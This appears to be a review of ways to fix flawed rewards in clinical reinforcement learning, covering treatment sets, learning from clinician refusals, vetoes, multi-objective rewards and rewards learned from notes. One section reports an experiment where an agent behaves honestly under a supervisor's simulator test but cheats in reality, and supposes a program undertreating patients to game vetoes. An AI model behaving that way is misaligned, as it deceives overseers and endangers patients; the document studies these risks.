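| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
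|---|---|---|
| Best single dose | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Any dose in the set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Offering a choice lowered the estimated value by 8% on one measure and 3% on the other, which Tang and colleagues consider close to their chosen margin of 5%. The larger fall exceeds that margin, even though the calculation spread the choice over all the doses in the set instead of always taking the worst one. The guarantee did not apply, because patients could return to earlier states and some rewards were negative. The estimates are also implausibly high. The observed return under the doctors was 73.1, and an estimate of 92 implies 96% survival in a group where 86% survived.

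Sicker patients had fewer near-equivalent doses. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of dose matters more for them, but the reward scale would also produce this pattern. A patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, so a 5% margin is 4.5 points, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. At 55% survival the value is 10, and the margin is only 0.25 percentage points. Below 50% the value is negative and no dose can meet the threshold. The patients for whom a doctor's judgement may matter most therefore get the least choice, partly because the designers set the zero value at 50% survival.

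More worryingly, when the program rated very high doses of both drugs best, it often rated no treatment almost as highly. The researchers, one of whom is a critical care physician, suggest that these patients were so ill that doing everything or nothing led to similar outcomes. But doctors' unrecorded reasons for withholding treatment could also explain why no treatment rated so highly. A doctor offered these two options learns little about which one the patient needs.

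### When the set leaves out the right treatment

Like Lizotte and Laber's thresholds, a set of treatments protects against a harm missing from the reward only if the reward still ranks the safer treatment near the top. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients and neither program's reward includes serious harm. The low dose has a true survival rate of 88% at both hospitals, but doctors at the second gave it mainly to patients who were already dying, so that hospital's program underestimates the rate.

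| Dose | Serious harm | Estimated survival, first hospital | Estimated survival, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 25% | 87% | 87% |
| Low | 5% | 88% | 80% |

If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, a 5% margin admits every dose with at least 85.5% estimated survival. The first hospital's doctors see all three doses and can choose the low one because they know about the harm. The second hospital's doctors see only the high and medium doses. They could still refuse both, but they may wrongly assume that the list includes every reasonable option. A margin of 12% would bring back the low dose, along with any other option whose estimated survival is above 79%.

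Even that margin would be far too small for the 200 patients with identical charts. Their estimated survival is 58% on the high dose and 82% on the low dose, so the list would include the high dose only if the margin were raised to 29%, or to 75% if the rewards are ±100.

### How doctors choose from a set

Valuing a set of treatments by its worst member is cautious, but doctors may rarely choose that member. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a set's value from the probability that the doctor picks each treatment. Those probabilities are unknown, so the paper assumes either that doctors choose at random or that they choose in proportion to past practice. If a set contains treatments with 90% and 80% survival, a random choice gives 85%. If doctors used to give the first treatment four times as often as the second, past practice gives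 88%. Both figures are only estimates, because seeing the list could change what doctors choose.

One of their methods keeps a treatment unless the data show that it is worse than another. It calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's outcome and drops a treatment only if its whole interval lies below another treatment's. Scarce data widen the intervals, so the lists are longer. But the method assumes that the records include every relevant reason for treatment, so with enough records it would still drop the high dose for the 200 patients.

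Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied set-valued policies to 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation. The reward was the number of follicles, which leaves out a dangerous overreaction of the ovaries to high hormone doses. Most patients had several acceptable doses, so a doctor could choose the lowest. This case is favourable because the safer treatment does nearly as well on the incomplete reward. On records of 32,480 accident victims who might need a massive transfusion, all the methods scored about the same as the doctors. The preferred method left the decision to the doctor in 15% of test cases. No doctor used the lists of treatments in either application.

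The best evidence that people can use such lists comes from outside medicine. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. People who could choose only from a program's list scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the program alone. Milani Fard and Pineau also found that people given lists of near-optimal actions navigated websites better than both unaided people and the computer.

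The players in the wildfire study were trying to maximize the same score that was used as the reward, so the study did not test whether people can make up for a harm missing from the reward. Straitouri and colleagues also found the best list size by trying many sizes on players, which a hospital could not do with septic patients. Their players had to choose from the list, but a doctor needs to be able to choose a treatment that is not on it.

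### Treating a refusal as a preference

A list gives doctors more choice without correcting the reward. In Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, researchers at the company Altitude propose learning a new reward from doctors' refusals. They adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models on people's choices between answers. If the program recommends treatment $r$ and the clinician gives $a'$ instead, the program records that the clinician preferred $a'$. The assumed probability of that preference is

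$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here $R$ is the reward the program is learning, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. The context $c$ includes how the clinic is paid, and $\kappa$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the clinician's capability in that area of medicine. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices more probable. A refusal therefore raises the reward of the treatment given and lowers that of the treatment refused.

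Singh and colleagues include capability because clinicians may refuse a good treatment that they don't know how to give. Their example is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug may agree with the guidelines but still refer the patient to a cardiologist. If most clinicians do this, a program that counts every refusal equally will stop recommending the drug.

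Whether the correction works depends on the weights $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Suppose 70 inexperienced clinicians with $\kappa = 0.2$ refuse the drug and 30 experts with $\kappa = 1$ accept it. The training formula multiplies each choice's contribution by $\beta$ again, so if both options start with equal rewards, each choice affects the reward in proportion to $\beta^2$. With $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = 1$, the experts' total effect is $30 \times 2^2 = 120$ and the others' is $70 \times 1.2^2 \approx 101$, so the program learns to favour the drug. If $\beta_1$ is lowered to 0.5, the totals are about 68 and 85, and the program learns to favour referral.

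The program also has to estimate each clinician's capability, by checking how well its current reward predicts their choices. This could rate an expert too low for refusing advice when the reward is wrong, and rate a clinician who accepts everything too high, since they always do what the program predicts. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the learned reward against patients' outcomes. That check needs careful causal analysis, because sicker patients may be more likely to get the alternative treatment.

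No one has published a test of any of this yet. Singh and colleagues developed the proposal while working on a live system at a single company. They report no experiment but say that validation is under way.

### Why refusals are ambiguous

Singh and colleagues sort refusals into five types, each of which calls for a different response:

| Reason for refusal | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
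| Missing information | The patient isn't taking a prescribed medicine, but the chart doesn't show it | The patient data |
| Clinical disagreement | An expert rejects a drug because of high potassium | The reward |
| Workload | The visit is too short to explain a new drug | Nothing in the reward |
| Local rules | A cardiologist must approve the drug | The description of the clinic |
| Lack of skill | The clinician has never started the drug | Support for the clinician |

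Habit and money can also produce a record that shows the same refused drug and the same referral in every case. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit has a financial reason to refer patients, and the program could learn to treat that interest as medical value. Singh and colleagues deliberately let the reward depend on payment and argue that refusals are most useful where clinics earn more for better outcomes. Paying for better outcomes reduces the conflict of interest, but it also gives clinics a reason to pursue a proxy, the measured outcome, at the expense of other outcomes.

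Existing alert systems show that a refusal may reveal little. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason for an override was that the clinician would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 17% the clinician would adjust the dose as recommended. Together these reasons accounted for 61% of overrides, so in most cases clinicians dismissed the alert but said they would follow its advice. In the kidney-disease study, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the reasons in clinicians' comments included disagreement, drug intolerance and leaving the decision to another doctor.

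Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a patient's home medicines that appears if doctors open the list before pharmacists have finished with it. A system can't learn anything about a doctor's medical preferences from the dismissal of that prompt.

Acceptances are also hard to interpret, as they were in the randomised insulin trial. Singh and colleagues expect each clinician to receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so a clinician who accepts 95% of them may be doing so without reading them.

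### Retraining a program whose doses doctors replace

A hospital may retrain a program on data from patients whose doctors refused some of its advice, without treating the refusals as preferences. Langlois and Everitt (2021) find in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the effect of such interventions depends on the learning algorithm. They add to the usual decision process a rule, such as a veto, that gives the probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that action $a$ actually happens when the program follows policy $\pi$ in state $s$.

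Q-learning updates the value of the action that actually happened towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum assumes that the program's highest-valued action will be carried out at the next step, so the learned policy ignores future vetoes. Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happened and so takes future vetoes into account, while Virtual Sarsa draws it from the program's own policy and so ignores them. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they can adapt to vetoes in any way that increases that reward.

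Langlois and Everitt showed the difference in a small simulation with a flawed reward. The program could do a task in a simulator or in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in the simulator and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before allowing the program to work in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulator and stopped it, with a 3-point penalty, if it exploited the flaw there.

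| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulator | Intended behaviour in reality | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Cheats | −3, because the supervisor stops it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Cheats | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

All 100 training runs gave these results. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the safest here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

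In a hospital, an algorithm that ignores vetoes when it learns can hurt patients in the same way as a ban that applies only at the bedside. In the earlier example of such a ban, treatment X gave 90% survival if a high dose followed and 60% if a low dose did, while treatment Y gave 80%. If doctors always refused the high dose, Q-learning would keep recommending X, even though survival would then be 60%, while Empirical Sarsa would learn to recommend Y.

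A program can also plan for refusals explicitly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that doctors follow the program with probability $\theta$ and otherwise keep to their usual practice:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

They then choose the advice that gives the best result under this mixture, and show that advice designed as if doctors will always follow it can do much worse than current practice. If doctors always gave X but accepted the later high dose only half the time, 75% of patients would survive, still fewer than with Y. X is the better advice only if doctors accept the high dose more than two-thirds of the time.

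Adapting to refusals can also be dangerous when the reward is wrong. Suppose the reward overvalues a high dose of vasopressor, and doctors refuse that dose unless blood pressure is very low. A program that accounts for vetoes could learn to undertreat patients early, so that their pressure falls and doctors accept the high dose later, because this would increase its total reward. No clinical study in this literature has found such behaviour.

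The result for Q-learning also requires every action to keep occurring in every state. A completely effective veto prevents this, because no new patient gets the refused dose. The estimated value of that dose then depends on older records or on a guess, and the program may keep recommending it.

The hospital needs to record both the dose the program recommends and the dose the patient receives. Suppose a high dose gives 60% survival and a moderate one 85%, and doctors replace 80% of the program's high-dose recommendations with the moderate dose. If the records list only the recommended dose, the high dose appears to give 80% survival. A hospital that later used the program without a veto would give these patients the high dose, and only 60% would survive. Recording only the dose given avoids this error but hides the doctors' refusals.

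### Recorded reasons and audits

Singh and colleagues recommend recording the clinician's alternative and asking for a reason that takes one or two clicks to give. Evidence from existing systems suggests that the reasons will often be poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. The most common reason, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless characters.

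Expert review can identify refusals that would mislead a program. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combinations put patients at risk or could make treatment less effective. If a program had treated all 496 as expert preferences, nearly a third of its training examples would have been wrong. Such a review is expensive, but a hospital could review a sample before using clinicians' refusals for training. It could also fix faulty alerts first.

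Accepted advice needs auditing too. Singh and colleagues propose looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary and giving early acceptances little weight. A stronger check would be to have another doctor choose a treatment for a sample of accepted cases without seeing the program's advice. If the second doctor's choices often differed from the accepted advice, that would suggest that acceptance was not a reliable sign of approval, although two good doctors can also choose different doses for sepsis.

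Neither kind of audit would reveal a treatment that the program no longer recommends. If clinicians wrongly refuse referrals to cardiologists, the program may learn to stop suggesting them. If it does, the refusal rate will fall, and patients who needed a cardiologist will get worse without any new refusals being recorded. Singh and colleagues therefore propose occasionally testing low-ranked recommendations on held-out cases and comparing the program's advice with clinical guidelines. They have not yet shown that these checks would find the missing referrals in time.

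## What the remedies share and where they differ

Every remedy depends on people getting something right. For example, a program that learns from clinicians' refusals works only if the recorded reasons reflect their medical judgement. The table compares the remedies by what people must get right, who decides it, which fault in the reward each remedy can repair, and what evidence exists apart from records of past treatment.

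| Remedy and main case | What people must still get right | Who decides it | Fault it can repair | Evidence beyond records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties: retrained AI Clinician | Hazards, thresholds and size of the penalty | Engineers and clinicians | Omitted harm | None |
| Separate objectives: antipsychotic drugs | List of objectives and how to measure them | Researchers write the list; patients and doctors choose the trade-off | Wrong weights | Random assignment in the trial, but no test of the charts on patients |
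| Average limits: OGSRL for sepsis | Costs, thresholds and limits that treatment can meet | Designers, partly from guidelines | Omitted harm | None, since its simulator came from records |
| Hard limits: insulin shield | Every dangerous dose and a safe fallback | Clinicians and engineers | Omitted harm with a known cause | Simulated patients |
| Potential-based shaping | The original reward and a final potential of zero | Designers | Late or rare outcome | Simulated robots |
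| Veto: sepsis and insulin | The doctor's own judgement | The doctor at the bedside | Any error the doctor recognises | 38 doctors in a simulated ward; a randomised insulin trial with only eight refusals |
| Sets of treatments: sepsis doses | A reward that ranks the right treatment near the top | Designers set the margin; doctors choose | Small omission | Games and website navigation |
| Learning from refusals | The reason for each refusal | Clinicians | Wrong weights or omitted harm | None yet |

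Patients have a direct say in only one row. In the others, designers or clinicians decide how much harm is acceptable.

Poor proxies are the hardest fault to repair because each penalty, limit or extra objective needs its own measurement, which can be as poor as the one in the original reward. Shirali and colleagues used doubtful measurements only to rule treatments out, which gives those measurements less influence but doesn't improve them.

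The last column contains little evidence. Zhao divides evidence into six stages: a clinically sensible problem, data that can support the comparison, estimates of the policy's value, stress tests, prospective studies, and monitoring after launch. The sepsis policies have value estimates and some stress tests, but it is doubtful that the data can support the comparison for any of them, because the records omit reasons for treatment. The randomised insulin trial tested the program's advice prospectively, but not the veto.

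### Weights, penalties and multipliers

Several of these remedies come down to one number, which sets how many points the program loses for harm:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{survival}} - w\,c_t$$

When survival and death are 200 points apart, a penalty of $P$ points is equivalent to a weight of $P/200$. A multiplier is the same weight, calculated from a limit on harm.

A hospital can use this to check its choices. Suppose a committee sets a harm limit and the algorithm returns a multiplier of 0.5. At that limit, the hospital gives up one life to prevent two serious harms. If the committee would not have accepted a penalty of 100 points per harm, its limit is too strict.

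The conversion doesn't always work. No weight selects policy C in the invented sepsis example, and a multiplier can't generally replace the limit it came from, because the best policy under that limit may have to randomise. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this attempt the "scalarization fallacy" and notes an exception for extreme limits. For instance, with a harm limit of 10%, everyone should get policy A, and a large enough fixed weight selects the same policy.

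A penalty can replace a ban only if it is larger than any possible gain from the banned dose. With rewards of ±100, no dose can gain more than 200 points, so in an exact calculation a larger penalty would work whenever a permitted dose exists. But grouping patients, as the AI Clinician does, can dilute even a penalty this large, whereas a ban can apply to each patient separately.

Some preferences have no equivalent in points at all. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to receive fluid at one of two decisions and a vasopressor at the other, in either order. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards at the two decisions, and F and V the two drugs. Both mixed courses must score higher than both repeated ones, but

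$$[r_1(F)+r_2(V)] + [r_1(V)+r_2(F)] = [r_1(F)+r_2(F)] + [r_1(V)+r_2(V)]$$

The two good courses have the same combined score as the two bad ones, so the good courses can't both score higher than both bad ones. This is a clinical version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that some tasks have no suitable reward and gives efficient algorithms for finding one when it exists. The problem here arises because the patient's state doesn't include the first drug. Once designers add it, $r_2$ can depend on that drug and the problem disappears.

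### Can one reward be enough?

Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They discuss intelligence in general, not medicine, but they treat reward as a single number. They argue that this number can represent attitudes to risk as well as weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods built for special cases usually don't generalise.

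Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with only one entry. They object that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities, such as safety first and speed only to break ties. They also note that evolution selects for reproduction, yet animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance changes with circumstances. This example also supports the case for a single reward, because it suggests that a process with one objective can produce creatures that balance several.

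The mathematical case against a single reward is stronger. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that one reward can rank every policy in the same order as a rule that combines several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore can't reproduce the rankings given by limits on harm, strict priorities or judging each policy by its worst objective.

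Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard by asking that a reward rank every policy correctly. They concede that some reward always makes a particular policy optimal if that policy doesn't randomise. A designer could make policy C optimal by giving a point for every dose that C would recommend, but the designer would already need to know C, leaving nothing to learn. Skalse and Abate ask for the whole ranking because programs rarely find the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason in medicine, where the records often lack enough evidence to support the best policy.

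They also prove that designers can't make a program cautious just by rewriting its rewards. If two rewards rank every possible course of treatment in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the two returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues' claim about risk because the two sides make different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Suppose a hospital considers four drops in oxygen in one patient, each lasting hours, worse than one such drop in each of four patients. If the reward subtracts 1 point for every drop, both cases lose 4 points. If the state includes the number of earlier drops, the reward can subtract 1 point for a patient's first drop, 2 for the second and so on, and the four drops in one patient lose 10 points.

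That solution needs more data. Recording the count as 0, 1, 2, 3 or "4 or more" would turn the AI Clinician's 750 patient states into 3,750, each with one-fifth as many records on average. A single reward can express more than its critics say it can if the state includes enough history, but hospitals may not have enough patients to learn from such a detailed state.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions instead of taking a side. They start from preferences over possible histories and show that a reward based on the latest step can represent them if and only if five axioms hold. The first four are standard in the theory of rational choice:

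- **Completeness:** any two prospects can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** a preference between two prospects doesn't change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.
- **Continuity:** if one prospect lies between two others in value, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the preference between them by a fixed discount. Bowling and colleagues let this discount depend on the step.

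They show with a small example that a limit on expected harm can break both independence and continuity. The invented sepsis policies give another example of the break in independence. Under a 20% harm limit, a hospital choosing one policy for everybody prefers A, with 10% harm, to B, with 30%. But if half the patients are certain to get A, the hospital prefers B for the other half, because overall harm is then exactly 20% and more patients survive. Its preference between A and B has reversed because of what other patients receive.

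This counts against average limits as much as against single rewards. A patient could fairly object that her treatment should not depend on how much harm strangers have suffered. The hospital has a better answer if treating the harm requires something scarce. If serious harm usually means dialysis and there are only 20 machines, the total number of patients harmed matters to every patient because it affects whether a machine is free.

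Completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two outcomes, is also doubtful in medicine. A patient may be unable to say whether a higher chance of survival is worth a higher chance of lasting disability, which is not the same as being indifferent. Pareto sets suit this patient better than a single reward because the patient doesn't have to answer before the options are known.

Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, which depends on what could happen as well as on what does, such as "always remain able to return to the starting point". A clinical example is avoiding medical dead-ends, states from which a patient can't be saved. They prove that an ordinary reward can represent such a goal in any one known environment, but that usually no single reward can represent it in all of them. If only one of two hospitals has dialysis, some states will be dead-ends only at the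 other, so the same fixed list of penalised states won't work for both.

A hospital need not train on a list of rewards forever. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, favours several objectives. One reader objected that combining them with a formula still produces a single, more complicated objective. The reader did see advantages in keeping the parts separate, since people can inspect them and change the formula later. The essay also warns that more objectives can make a program's behaviour harder to predict, and that each needs a sensible scale so that one doesn't dominate.

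Keeping objectives separate in medicine seems most useful because it lets people inspect and revise the trade-offs between them. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a program computes policies for many trade-offs, and people choose one and review the results. If the trade-off was wrong, they pick another policy without retraining. If the estimates were wrong, the program needs more training. If the objectives left out a harm, designers must change the system itself.

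A clinical team could follow this advice and still train its final policy on a single reward, after people have seen the separate total for each objective and chosen the weights. The team should first check that a weighted sum of the objectives can select the policy it wants. Hard bans can stay outside the reward. They limit which doses are available, so they are compatible with either side of the dispute.

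### Learning one reward from clinical notes

The strongest alternative to these remedies is to keep a single reward but learn a better one. Basu and colleagues want researchers to benchmark reward designs and publish them as contributions in their own right. Better rewards would address the weakness the other remedies share, which is their reliance on hand-picked measurements. Doctors already write down broader judgements of how patients fared, and these can include harms that no designer thought to list.

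*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026) tries to turn such judgements into a reward. Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. A large language model processed each patient's discharge summary and scored the course of illness from 1 to 5. Patients who died scored 1 or 2, and survivors scored 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment.

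Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed exactly with a clinician 72% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applied the scoring instructions much as clinicians would.

The researchers then compared pairs of patients. A neural network learned a reward for each combination of state and dose, so that the patient with the better summary tended to have the higher total:

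$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(R_i - R_j), \qquad R_i = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability. The team gave more weight to pairs whose scores were further apart and whose summaries were both informative. They also required a wider gap in total reward between patients whose scores differed more. They then trained policies on this reward and several others, using the same version of conservative Q-learning.

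The researchers measured how far doctors' actual doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse as that distance grew. They couldn't compare the policies by estimated return because each policy had a different reward. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance rises by one standard deviation, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity.

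| Outcome | Reward from notes | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital death (log-odds) | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Fluid in each four-hour step, mL | +61 | +18 | +17 | +15 |

The policy learned from notes did about as well as the others on survival and was more strongly associated with recovery. This pattern held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, where the team reused the reward but retrained the policies.

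The last column is a reason for caution, because patients whose treatment was further from the random doses came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, even though those doses contain no medical knowledge. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but this one is about four-fifths the size of the survival policy's. This is probably because random doses are usually moderate or high, so the patients furthest from them received little treatment because they were less ill. The adjustment for severity evidently did not remove this difference.

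The result for fluid follows partly from how the measure is defined. If a policy recommends low doses, patients whose doses were far from the recommendation must have received more. A policy that withheld both drugs from everyone might therefore score very well on this test, and it would have been a better control than random doses.

The learned reward can also absorb the bias in the records. Among the 200 patients with identical charts, the dose made no difference. Yet when each survivor is paired with each patient who died, the survivor had the low dose in 77% of the pairs that differ in dose. The plain form of the preference formula would therefore give the low dose a reward 1.19 points higher. If the reward were for survival, a randomised trial could later show that the doses were equally good, but the learned reward would still score the low dose higher in that trial because the bias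 is part of the reward itself.

Reading notes also involves value judgements. The instructions to the language model rank a long, expected death above a sudden one that might have been prevented, and discharge to a hospice above both. The training treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though few families would think a slower death as great an improvement as a full recovery. Zhao accepts that language may make rewards easier to specify, but insists that designers should be able to trace each part of the reward to what the people affected said they wanted.

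The score covers the whole hospital stay, but the doses come from at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. Successful surgery in the second week can therefore raise the reward for doses given in the first. The relevance ratings reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

Even so, this approach may be the best available response to poor proxies, and a hospital could use the learned score as one objective among several. Notes written during the stay might be even more useful as part of the patient's state, because they sometimes record why a doctor chose a dose, information that most of these programs lack.

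### One recommendation, four remedies

Combining remedies can catch more errors, but the order matters. Suppose a program has these estimates for a patient with septic shock:

| Vasopressor dose | Estimated survival | Estimated serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 86% | 8% |
| Moderate | 84% | 12% |
| Low | 78% | 5% |
| None | 70% | 6% |

The hospital bans the very high dose. If the program applies the ban first and then removes any dose that is worse than another on both objectives, the moderate and low doses remain. With a weight of 0.2 on harm, the moderate dose scores 0.816 and the low dose 0.770, so the program recommends the moderate one.

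If the system compares the objectives first, it discards the moderate dose because the very high dose scores better on both. The ban then removes the very high dose and leaves only the low one, which lowers estimated survival by six percentage points. Bans should therefore come before any comparison, both in training and at the bedside.

Shaping has already done its work during training and doesn't affect the ranking in the table. It also combines safely with weighted objectives, because a weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential. But it can upset a limit. If designers shape the cost as well as the reward, and the final potential is zero, the measured cost becomes

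$$J_c' = J_c - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

If shaping is applied to the cost with an average starting potential of 0.05, a policy that harms 22% of patients appears to harm 17% and so to meet a 20% limit. The hospital must check its limit against the original cost. Shaping can also change which doses fall within 5% of the best, because a percentage margin depends on where zero is.

Finally, the doctor sees the moderate dose, preferably with the low dose and both sets of estimates beside it, and can accept either dose or choose something else.

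Suppose the estimates are wrong because doctors gave the moderate dose mainly to patients who already looked better at the bedside. In truth, 76% survive on the moderate dose and 80% on the low one. The moderate dose is ordinary, so no ban applies. Comparing two objectives doesn't help, since both estimates come from the same healthier patients, and shaping doesn't change the ranking. The doctor has the best chance of catching the error, because she may notice that this patient does not look better. But she may miss it if she shares the prescribing habits that produced the records, since the recommendation matches them.

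A faulty measurement can undermine every remedy at once. If a pulse oximeter reads too high in a patient with dark skin, the same reading enters the program's state, the safety cost and the potential, and appears on the doctor's monitor.

A harm that nobody specified can be even easier to miss. Suppose the moderate dose causes memory problems that appear months after discharge. Nobody has banned the dose for that reason or listed memory as an objective. The potential doesn't account for memory either, and the intensive care doctor never sees the patient again. A reward learned from discharge summaries would also miss the harm, because doctors write them before the problems appear.

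Such shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding more checks. Suppose bans, separate objectives and a veto each miss 20% of harmful recommendations, and shaping catches none. If the misses were independent, 8 in 1,000 harmful recommendations would reach patients. If 5% of harmful recommendations had a cause that defeats every check, and the misses were independent for the rest, about 58 in 1,000 would reach patients. To catch the 50 with the shared cause, the hospital needs information that none of its checks already uses, such as arterial blood samples to test the oximeter or a follow-up visit after six months.
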